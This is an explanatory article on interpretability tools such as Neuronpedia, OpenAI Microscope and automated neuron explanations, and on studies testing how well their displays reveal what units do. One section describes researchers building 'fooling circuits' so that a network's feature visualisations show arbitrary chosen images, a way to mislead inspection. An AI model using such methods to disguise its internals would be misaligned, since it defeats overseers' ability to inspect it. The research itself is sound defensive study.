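# Neuron and feature browsers as tools for understanding AI models

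## What a neuron or feature browser shows

A neuron browser or feature browser is an interactive viewer, usually a website, for inspecting the inner parts of an artificial neural network one at a time. Each part has its own page, which shows text or images the part reacts to, some statistics, the outputs it makes more or less likely and, in most cases, a short description. Early viewers covered networks that recognise images, but most current ones cover language models, the networks behind chatbots. Neuronpedia, an open-source website, holds 8.6 million neurons from 10 models according to its *Introduction*, and its home page offers a search over more than 50 million other learned units.

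### Tokens, neurons and scores

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, which splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 into "1" and "776". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. It then outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

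A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and its activation is the value it takes on a particular token or image. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example in which a neuron receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer below and has weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results gives an activation of 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A final step changes any negative total to zero, so another neuron in the example, whose total is about −3.02, has an activation of 0.

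This arithmetic is straightforward, and the program that carries it out is fairly short. A programmer could read all of it and still not learn why the model answers one question well and another badly, because the behaviour depends on the weights. Training adjusted these millions or billions of numbers until the model predicted text well, and no comment in the code records what any of them is for. The toy neuron has the same problem on a small scale, since we can see its three weights but can't tell from them what its purpose is, if it has one. An obvious remedy is to run a lot of text through the model, note where the neuron's activation is high, and look at those places. A browser is a large collection of such notes.

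### Neurons, superposition and features

A neuron browser would work best if each neuron stood for one thing. Researchers in the early days of the field hoped for this, but they found that neurons were active for many unrelated things, which is called being polysemantic (Google DeepMind, 2024). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. A much-cited neuron in an image network responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

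One possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In a layer with only two neurons, the two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and three concepts can each have their own direction on that plane, spaced evenly around the centre. As long as the concepts seldom occur together, you can tell from the point's position which one is present, but each neuron responds to at least two of them.

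The arrows in that picture are what researchers in this area call features: directions in the space of a layer's activations. Bricken and colleagues write the activations **x** on a given token as

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a direction and each *f* says how strongly that feature is active. Most of the *f* values are zero on any one token. A small auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder, finds the directions, and together they form a dictionary. One of the features in the Anthropic dictionary responds to Arabic script. It draws on at least 27 different neurons, and when the researchers looked for neurons with Arabic text among their twenty strongest examples they found a single neuron with a single such example. Someone paging through the neurons of that model would never have noticed that it handled Arabic script in any special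 way.

"Unit" is a convenient word for either a neuron or a feature, since browsers present both in much the same way.

### One page, item by item

Feature 21474 has its own page on Neuronpedia. It is one of 24,576 features in a dictionary that the researcher Joseph Bloom trained on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model that is tiny by today's standards.

The page has two labels near the top, "references to characters and elements from the Star Wars universe" and "references to the Jedi and their related characters or concepts", each written by a different OpenAI model. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the site, explains that a language model receives the passages on which the feature is most active and describes what they appear to have in common. Visitors can add their own labels and vote on existing ones, and some labels have a score of up to 100, which a language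 model also calculates. Each label is a guess, and because the two Star Wars labels differ in breadth, a reader can't tell from the labels alone which fits the feature better.

Such a page mainly shows top-activating examples, the passages from a large body of text on which the unit reaches its highest values, with colour on the tokens where it is active. Anthropic's browser adds passages from lower down the range, so readers can see whether the pattern holds when the activation is, for example, half as strong. Readers can also check a label against the examples, and sometimes it fits poorly. On Stanford NLP's *Concept* page for a feature labelled "references to specific places and their characteristics", the top passages include one about New York's financial district, one that likens database software to a marketplace, and one that likens pre-diabetes to a neighbourhood. All three mention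 places, but they also all make comparisons ("akin to", "analogous to", "think of it like"), so the label may describe the wrong common element.

A histogram shows how often the unit takes each level of activation. The density, shown next to it, is the share of tokens on which the unit is active. For the Star Wars feature, it is 0.130%, or about one token in 770. The page draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, a little over three million tokens. At that rate, the feature would be active on about 4,000 of them, so a reader who studies twenty has seen about 0.5% of the tokens on which it is active.

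The browser next shows two lists of output tokens, those the feature promotes and those it suppresses. The promoted list starts with "Skywalker" (1.17), "Awakens" (0.96), "Vader" (0.95) and "Kenobi" (0.94), followed by "Trooper", "Solo", "Rebels", "lightsaber" and "Leia". Each number is roughly how much the token's logit would rise per unit of activation if nothing between the feature and the output interfered. The suppressed list starts with "Vog", "iard" and "esters" and has no evident theme. This is common, so readers learn to skip the list, but it is sometimes worth reading, as some features with cats in their labels will show below.

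Last, visitors can type their own text into a box. The site runs the model on it and colours the tokens on which the feature is active. Lin and Bloom (2024), in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, call this crucial for checking one's understanding, because the strongest examples can mislead. They tried this feature on a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and it was active on both names, which fits either label. To tell which label is better, one would need to test a sentence about the films' spaceships or droids that mentions no Jedi, and perhaps one about a real person named Skywalker.

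### What the unit responds to

A visitor to the Star Wars page may conclude that the feature responds to text about Star Wars, that it makes the model write about Star Wars, or that it reveals how the model processes the subject. Visitors can easily move from one conclusion to the next, but each needs quite different evidence.

A claim that a unit responds to a subject requires both specificity (the subject is present when the unit is active) and sensitivity (the unit is active when the subject is present). Bricken and colleagues checked both for the Arabic feature, using an automatic measure of how Arabic a piece of text is. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Among those active tokens, the share in Arabic script rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. A page that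 displayed only the strongest activations would therefore make the feature look more specific than it is.

Sensitivity is harder to see in a browser because a gallery of passages on which a unit is active leaves out the passages on which it stays at zero. In a random sample, the Arabic feature missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, in five places, and another Arabic feature was active in each of them. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the measure of Arabic text was 0.74, which is substantial but well short of perfect. These are also favourable cases. The researchers say they chose features whose subject a simple program can recognise, and no such program exists for text about fantasy games, for example.

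Typing in one's own text can reveal what a browser's examples don't show. Luger and colleagues examined an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and saw from examples that it links the two halves of years such as 1776. The examples were consistent with the head doing this for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried successive years in the same sentence, the strong link held only up to 1986.

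### What the unit causes

A unit that responds to a subject may not push the model towards it, as three features on Neuronpedia with similar labels show. In layer 20 of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, a feature labelled as relating to cats and felines promotes "cats", "feline", the Spanish "gatos", the Indonesian "kucing" and two cat emoji. In layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, a feature labelled "words related to cats" promotes "cats" and "kittens" but also "aclysm", "chers" and "fish". These look like the endings of *cataclysm*, *catchers* and *catfish*, so part of the feature's effect seems to concern spelling. In layer 6 of another version of Gemma 2, a feature labelled "references to cats" has "cat" at the top of its list of suppressed tokens.

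A feature's label may not reveal which words the feature promotes or suppresses. For example, a feature that Neuronpedia lists under "documentation links and related topics" suppresses "documentation" and "official", the latter in several languages, and promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation". This makes sense if the word "documentation" has just appeared and section titles are about to follow.

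Even the lists of promoted and suppressed tokens do not show a feature's actual effect. The browser computes them by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights, without running the model on any text. Bricken and colleagues note that this could overstate a feature's influence in several ways. For example, the effect might be too small to matter at the activations that occur in practice, or the feature might be active only where other features have already made the promoted tokens very unlikely. The calculation is a good approximation for their model, which had a single layer. But the early cat feature in GPT-2 Small is followed by ten of the model's twelve layers, and any of them may use the feature in ways the list does not capture.

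A sparse autoencoder is trained on a model's activations, so it could in principle pick up patterns in the training text that the model doesn't use. To show that a unit affects the model's behavior, a researcher has to change the unit and see how the behavior changes.

One way to test a unit's effect on the output is ablation, which means setting the unit to zero or another fixed value and comparing the output with and without it. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues ran a passage up to the layer in question, subtracted the feature's contribution and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic script got worse, and the prediction of a full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts, got better. Feucht and Bau describe a similar test on a network that classifies scenes, where removing a single unit that responded to snow lowered the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to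 10%.

Steering sets a unit higher or lower than it would naturally be. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) use the example of a cat feature. They rewrite the model's activations as features, raise the one for cats, convert the result back and let the model continue from there. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the Arabic feature at the highest value they had observed, and found that the change in the model's continuation agreed with their reading of the feature.

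Ablation shows what a unit contributes to the output on a given text, while steering shows what it can do when forced on, possibly in a situation that would never arise naturally. The effect of steering also depends on context. In an image generator that Feucht and Bau discuss, raising the "door" units adds doors to buildings but does nothing in the sky. An ablation that has no effect is ambiguous, because a neighbouring unit may carry the same information. The handful of Arabic features in one dictionary suggests that this can happen.

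### What the model as a whole is doing

Publicity tends to make the most ambitious claim. When Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of learned features for its Gemma models, it said that the tools let researchers look inside the models and "see what they're thinking about". A unit page alone cannot establish this, even with a perfect label and a convincing ablation. One would also need to know which other units were active on the same prompt, how they influenced one another, and how much of the model's computation the whole set accounts for. Bricken and colleagues consider a dictionary useful only if its features explain a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by how well the model still predicts text when the features replace the layer. They take no side on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description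 after the fact, although finding similar features in two separately trained models inclines them to think that features exist beyond any one model.

Browsing can correct a mistaken account of what a component does overall. Earlier work had identified an attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that picks out the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues opened it in their viewer, none of its top-activating examples was a multiple-choice question. Their best guess, of which they are not fully convinced, is that the head helps the model repeat any earlier content it has marked as relevant, including exam answers. They report that a head's behaviour across all data "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". But someone who had seen only the general examples would have had little reason to think of multiple choice.

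Some tools are designed to keep these claims separate. Li, Wen and Jiang (2025) made ConceptViz, which guides users through finding a feature for a concept, interpreting it, and then checking it against the model's behaviour. They report from a user study that it makes researchers' work easier. Most browsers leave the order of work to the visitor, who may read a label, recognise a few examples and stop. A specialist who stops there at least knows which experiments are missing. The makers of these tools have only partly tested whether browsing supports more than a claim about what a unit responds to, and whether it supports even that much for a visitor with no training in the field.

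## Galleries of image-network neurons and tests of their viewers, 2015 to 2023

Viewers for image networks appeared several years before the language-model browsers described above. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers tested the viewers' pictures on more than 2,000 people, most of them online crowd workers. The networks were mainly image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories such as "fireboat" and "grey whale". For each photograph, a classifier computes a logit for every category, much as a language model does for every token.

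### Watching a layer respond

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues released an early viewer, the Deep Visualization Toolbox, with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). It ran a classifier on live webcam video and drew the activations of a whole layer as the scene changed. The classifier was a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, so each set of weights produces a grid of activations called a channel. One later layer had 256 channels of 13 by 13 activations, which the program tiled across the screen as small grey pictures. Most galleries of image networks have one page per channel, and people loosely call each channel a neuron, although a 13 by 13 channel contains 169 neurons.

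Selecting a channel opened panels showing the nine training images with the highest activations, nine synthetic images, and the parts of the training images that had produced the response. For channel 151, the top nine training images all showed human faces, but the channel also responded to the face of a cat in front of the webcam and to lions in a photograph the researchers loaded. Users could move, cover or combine objects, which no fixed gallery allows.

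The top nine training images for another channel in the same layer showed only dog faces, but the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket in the webcam picture. Only its synthetic images hinted at the flowers. As with the Arabic feature, the strongest examples alone make the channel look more specific than it is.

Yosinski and colleagues concluded from using the tool that single channels often detect things like text, fruit and faces, even though ImageNet has no category for faces. They had expected more of the information to be spread across many channels. They also noted that some channels matched no natural object or part.

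### Making an image by gradient ascent

The synthetic images come from a method called gradient ascent, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had applied to neurons in 2009. In gradient ascent, as the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) explains, the weights stay frozen and the program adjusts the image instead:

1. Start with an image of random noise and run the network on it.
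2. Read the activation of the chosen neuron.
3. Calculate, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. This list of numbers is the gradient.
4. Change each pixel a little, in proportion to its number in the list.
5. Repeat until the activation is high enough or a set number of steps has passed.

We can work through a single step with the toy neuron from earlier, which had inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and an activation of 0.666. Its gradient is its three weights (0.34, −0.02 and 1.01), because each weight is how much the activation changes per unit of that input. Adding a tenth of each weight to its input makes the inputs 0.234, 0.398 and 0.701, and raises the activation to about 0.780. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recalculate it at every step.

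Nothing in these steps keeps the image realistic. The usual result is a dense pattern of noise that activates the neuron strongly and means nothing to a person. Yosinski and colleagues therefore corrected the image after every step:

**x** ← *r*(**x** + *η* ∂*a*/∂**x**)

Here **x** is the image, *a* is the neuron's activation, *η* is the step size and *r* is the correction. One correction shrinks all pixel values slightly, another blurs the image, and two more blank out pixels that are faint or contribute little to the activation. The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the resulting images and kept four combinations. So when a finished image looks meaningful, it is partly because people chose settings that produce such images.

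Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used a different kind of correction on GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier also known as InceptionV1. Before each step, their program randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. This removes noise patterns that depend on the exact position of every pixel but keeps recognisable shapes such as eyes and wheels. After 2,560 steps the images were striking, and the researchers published one for every channel of the network. Google's announcement, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), claimed that this made it possible to visualise what every neuron detects, but the article itself warned that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own.

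Its main argument for synthetic images was that they can, in principle, separate what activates a neuron from what usually appears alongside it. A neuron whose top photographs all show dogs could be responding to the eyes, the fur or something that merely tends to appear near dogs. Gradient ascent adds to the image only what raises the activation. However, the corrections bring in assumptions of their own. Weak corrections leave the image mostly noise, while very strong ones, such as a second network trained to produce realistic pictures, can make it unclear which details come from the neuron.

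A single synthetic image can also give too narrow a view of what a channel responds to. For one channel, the image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture looked like a better description. They checked this against real photographs and found it broadly right. One photograph showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

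### Mapping combinations of neurons

Other neurons, like the cat-and-car neuron mentioned earlier, responded to odd mixtures of things, which made some of the same researchers doubt that single neurons were the right thing to display. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues compared neurons to letters, which are less useful than common words for understanding English. Their atlas therefore shows combinations of neurons that activate together.

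To build an activation atlas, the researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and picked one random position in each, away from the edges. They recorded the activations of all the neurons in one layer at that position, which gave them a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each. A program called UMAP then placed each list as a dot on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers drew a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each cell, and used gradient ascent to make an image whose activations pointed in the same direction as the average. They labelled each cell with the category whose logit it most supported, according to an approximate calculation.

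The map of a middle layer has animal heads in one corner, followed by fur, legs and the ground underfoot, then beaches and water. When the researchers highlighted the cells that supported "fireboat", they found clusters of windows, cranes and water. Such a map gives an overview that thousands of separate pages can't, but it also involves more choices by its makers. The layout can change considerably with the settings of the mapping program, and a badly chosen grid can hide a concept by averaging it with others. A smooth path across the map, such as one from a single person to a crowd, may not be smooth among the original activations. The atlas contains only what occurred in the sampled photographs.

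The researchers used the map to predict how the network would behave. In a comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed a cell on the shark side that resembled the red stitching of a baseball, and guessed that the network used the same detector for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top category changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and the category changed to the intended one in about 40% of images, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each image.

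This is good evidence that a display can suggest a true and surprising hypothesis about what a network does. However, the display's makers chose the comparisons, and they say that many comparisons reveal no such patch. They were also experts with access to the network, so we can't tell from the test what an ordinary visitor would learn from the map.

### OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pages for the neurons of eight vision models (its announcement also gives the number as nine). According to InfoQ (2020), the pages included synthetic images, the dataset images with the strongest activations, and plots of each unit's response to families of artificial images. All of these already existed, but OpenAI said Microscope cut the time needed to look something up from minutes to seconds. It credited this speed with helping its researchers find unexpected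 neurons, such as ones that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail. Visitors also no longer had to compute the images themselves, which could take hundreds of hours on specialised processors for a whole network.

Each neuron also had its own web address. OpenAI gave the example of a researcher who thinks that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from the previous layer. Anyone who doubted this could open the three neurons' pages. But the pages only gave evidence about what each neuron responds to. To test whether the wheel and window neurons drive the car neuron, a reader would need the weights between them, and preferably an experiment.

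### Predicting which image activates a unit

By 2020, synthetic images were popular, but researchers disagreed about how much they revealed. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine at the opposite extreme. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

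The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the 2017 method, and 92% of the time with ordinary ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. With the photographs, they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the questions they got right. Without any examples, they did little better than chance. If we assume that participants either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew it in 64% of cases with the synthetic images and 84% with the photographs.

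In a second experiment, 23 participants again did better with photographs (91% accuracy) than with synthetic images in the same layout (72%). The photograph score hardly changed from the first experiment, but the synthetic score fell ten points, so the earlier 82% may overstate how much synthetic images help. When participants saw only one example, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image. Images from the bottom of the activation range also helped, and some participants said they had relied on them.

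People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't, and participants scored only slightly higher on channels that looked especially clear to the researchers than on random ones. These results count against the common suspicions that only specialists can read these galleries and that published examples are far better than the rest. However, the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

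Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage, because the questions were about photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, which seems right for a browser's purposes. But a participant who sees nine dogs and then picks the dog has answered correctly without learning whether the channel responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole face. Synthetic images were supposed to reveal this.

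### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

The team designed a second task in response to similar points from reviewers and audiences. For *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. The square lowered the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more, so knowing that the unit was related to dogs was no longer enough.

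The study involved 323 crowd workers and two experts, who were its first authors. Chance was again 50%. Each worker saw one kind of example or none:

- With no examples, accuracy was 60%.
- With synthetic images, it was 67% (the paper's abstract gives 68%).
- With photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, it was between 66% and 67%.

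Only the group without examples differed significantly from the others. The two experts did just 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. People who saw examples scored only about four percentage points higher than simple rules that ignore the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained more visible gave 63%, and so did always choosing the one whose square covered the area with less contrast.

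These results count strongly against the argument that synthetic images show causes better than photographs do. They are weaker evidence that people can't learn causes from pictures at all. A fixed square may cover only part of what the unit responds to, and for some photographs the two squares had fairly similar effects on the unit. Accuracy tended to be higher where the effects differed more, and it varied greatly between units. People found one unit that apparently responded to yellow and black together easy, but did barely better than guessing on many others.

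### Nine networks compared

Both experiments used a single network from 2014, and newer ones might be easier to read. If superposition is what makes neurons hard to read, a bigger network should have room to give more concepts their own neurons. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the earlier two-photograph task, collecting over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 crowd workers about 767 randomly chosen units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images.

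With photographs as examples, accuracy was about 80% for every network, against a chance level of 50%. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and accuracy was slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both, including one trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, even though such training makes synthetic images clearer. More accurate classifiers were no easier to understand with photographs, and they seemed somewhat harder to understand with synthetic images.

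Increasing size alone therefore did not make neurons clearer over a thirteenfold range of sizes. Superposition could still be correct, since a larger network may learn more concepts and have just as little room for each as before. The steady 80% accuracy is also limited evidence of clarity, because the questions used photographs from the two ends of each unit's range. The researchers report that accuracy "breaks down dramatically" when the task becomes harder.

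### Networks built to mislead

People can learn about a neuron from a synthetic image only if the image is related to the neuron's normal behaviour. Robert Geirhos, who had worked on the 2020 and 2021 experiments, showed with colleagues in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that the two can be unrelated. They added what they call a fooling circuit to a classifier. Gradient ascent on the classifier's neurons then produced whatever images the researchers had chosen, such as the Mona Lisa or the images normally produced for other neurons. The network still classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as before.

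This is possible because gradient ascent starts from noise and passes through images that look nothing like photographs. A network can respond differently to such images than to photographs, and tests on photographs alone will not reveal the difference. Even a clear synthetic image therefore does not prove what a neuron does on natural input. This matters most when a network's supplier has a reason to hide something, because anyone who can modify the network can also change what its gallery shows.

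Geirhos and colleagues built their fooling circuits on purpose and needed access to the network to do it, so their work doesn't show that ordinary training produces such circuits. In the unmodified InceptionV1, synthetic images helped people predict responses to real photographs correctly 72 to 82% of the time, which would be unlikely if the images were unrelated to those responses. For an ordinary network, it is sensible to treat a synthetic image as a useful clue that needs checking against real examples.

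### What prediction accuracy measures

In the two-photograph task, a high score means that people can use a unit's examples to sort new images from the extremes of its range. A gallery that fails even this test is of little use, but someone can pass it with a wrong idea of the unit. The channel that responded to dog faces and, less strongly, to flowers is an example. A person who believed it detected only dogs would choose correctly whenever a question paired a top dog photograph with an image from the bottom of the range, and would never find out about the flowers.

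People can also choose the right image without a clear idea of what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and four participants said that their gut feeling was more reliable than careful thought. So 92% accuracy doesn't mean that people could write a correct label for 92% of units. The task doesn't test how units work together or how a unit affects the network's output, which the baseball patches did test. Participants also didn't have to decide which of thousands of units deserved attention, which is much of the work in a real browser.

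It is unclear whether research from 2025 and 2026 has changed these findings. The experiments covered image classifiers available by 2023, so their percentages can't simply be applied to browsers for language models. Those browsers mostly show real text, which corresponds to the photographs that did best in these experiments. But a person can take in nine photographs at a glance, while twenty passages take time to read, and what they have in common is often harder to see.

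## OpenAI's GPT-2 neuron viewer and machine-written explanations, 2021 to 2023

Real passages of text avoid the doubts about synthetic images, but they can mislead readers in a different way, as a team at Google described in 2021. Two years later, OpenAI published a viewer for GPT-2's neurons in which another language model had written a label for each neuron.

### Neuron 221 in BERT

BERT is a Google language model from 2018 that turns text into numbers for other programs to use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and five colleagues took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for a whole sentence, treated each number as a neuron, and looked up the sentences with the highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of questions from the website Quora asked what various songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates,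 such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In the top sentences from a sample of novels, characters took a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase and pockets. Browsers built on these three collections would have led careful readers to three different labels for the same neuron in the same model.

To find out how common this was, the researchers picked neurons at random and collected each one's top ten sentences from one of four datasets, which held 624,712 sentences in all. They did the same for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons, and drew sets of ten sentences at random as a control. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. On average,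 a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

The result for random directions is at least as much of a problem for browsers as the one for neuron 221. There is no reason to think that a random mixture of BERT's neurons has a particular function, yet the top examples for such mixtures looked just as meaningful. A clear pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit has a special role in the model.

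The researchers' explanation is mostly geometric. If each sentence is a dot in space and a neuron is an arrow, the neuron's top sentences are the dots farthest along the arrow. Each dataset occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its position, so the farthest Quora dots and the farthest Wikipedia dots are in different places. BERT also puts similar sentences close together, so the ten dots in one region that are farthest along any arrow are often neighbours with a common subject.

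To check the second part, they measured how closely the distances among top sentences matched the distances between ordinary neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. Sets with a pattern scored higher, as predicted, but both values are so low that neighbourhood is very unlikely to explain the patterns fully. The annotators may also have read some of the patterns into the sentences. One annotator found a pattern in just over half of the directions, while another reported 1.6 patterns per direction.

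Some directions in BERT have a meaning that holds across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. Within a single dataset, a word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose for 23 to 30% of the neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than expected by chance but a small fraction of the share found in any single dataset.

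These percentages may not apply to browsers for models like GPT-2, which show an activation for every token, often in passages from a broad sample of web text. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested repeating the work with single tokens. Their main advice, to test an interpretation on several datasets, is still hard to follow in a browser that takes all its examples from one dataset.

### From Neuroscope to automatic explanations

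In 2022, the researcher Neel Nanda released Neuroscope, an early large gallery of neurons from language models. Each neuron had a page showing the 20 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, on which it was most active. One of Nanda's examples, neuron 456 in a one-layer model, is active on the word "the" after "love", apparently in comments on arts and crafts blogs.

Visitors to Neuroscope had to work out for themselves what the passages had in common. Doing this for every neuron in a model would take far too long. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons, and someone who spent one minute on each would need 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

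In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4, the company's strongest model at the time, write a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then estimate how good each label was. They called these labels explanations.

### Explain, simulate and score

The method has three roles for language models, which the class notes in Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* call the subject model, the explainer and the simulator. The subject model was GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 played the other two roles. For each neuron, the process had three steps:

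1. **Explain.** GPT-4 received passages in which the neuron was active. According to EleutherAI, a research group that later developed its own version of the method, the prompt listed one token per line with its activation next to it. GPT-4 then wrote a short description. One of the results, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
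2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 received the explanation and some text, but not the neuron's real activations on that text. It estimated the activation on every token from the explanation alone.
3. **Score.** A program compared the estimates with the real activations.

The idea behind the second step is that a good explanation should let a reader who has never seen the neuron predict its behaviour. The step resembles the experiments in which people predicted a channel's response to new photographs from its examples, but here a model makes the prediction from only a sentence.

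A small example shows how the scoring works. Lecture slides from National Taiwan University, *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), include a neuron for which GPT-4 wrote "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly". Suppose the text is "Fix it properly right away", that each word is one token, and that the simulator mistakes "right" for a word about correctness. The activations here are invented:

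| | Fix | it | properly | right | away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The score is the correlation between the two rows. If *a* is a real activation and *s* a simulated one, with averages *ā* and *s̄*, the formula is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²]

The real activations average 2 and the simulated ones average 3. For "properly", the real activation is 6 above its average and the simulated one is 5 above, which adds 30 to the top of the fraction. "Right" adds 0, because its real activation equals the average, and the other three words add 6 each, for a total of 48. The squared differences from the average sum to 48 for the real activations and 68 for the simulated ones, so the score is 48 / √(48 × 68), or about 0.84.

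A perfect simulation would score 1, and estimates unrelated to the real activations would score around 0. This explanation's score of 0.84 would make it one of OpenAI's best, even though the simulator was badly wrong about one of the two words that activated the neuron. OpenAI's scoring program, *explanations.py*, can also calculate a stricter score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the average real activation. Here the errors add up to 5 and the real activations to 10, so the stricter score is 0.5.

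The program's preferred score is correlation. One advantage is that correlation ignores scale, so the result would still be 0.84 if every simulated value were doubled. That seems reasonable, because the simulator is given only an English phrase, which doesn't indicate whether the neuron typically reaches 8 or 80. But it also means that 0.84 is not a percentage, and in particular not the share of tokens on which the explanation is right.

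### Scores for 307,200 neurons

OpenAI acknowledges in a shorter article with the same title as its paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly. It found over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, which it takes to mean that, according to GPT-4, they account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. It adds that most of these neurons are not very interesting.

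Huang, Geiger and three co-authors, whose test of the explanations follows, put the number of neurons that reached 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. This is easy to confuse with 1.7%, which people have quoted as the share of neurons in GPT-2 XL that are readable. That share would be about 5,200 neurons, three times as many as reached 0.8, so if it comes from the same scores, it must use a lower cut-off. Such a figure counts neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict, to some chosen standard, from an explanation it had written. A person might understand more or fewer neurons than that.

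A low score has several possible causes. The neuron may be polysemantic, so that no short phrase covers it, or it may respond to something for which people have no word. GPT-4 may also have missed a pattern that is there, or written a good explanation and then simulated it badly. OpenAI's experiments give some idea of how much each matters:

- GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and OpenAI found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't understand. Some of the low scores are therefore the explainer's fault.
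- Scores rose when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. They also rose with more capable explainers.
- Scores rose when the researchers trained subject models with a different activation function, the rule that converts a neuron's total into its activation. So the design of the network also affects how well short phrases can describe its neurons.
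- Scores were lower for larger subject models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain.

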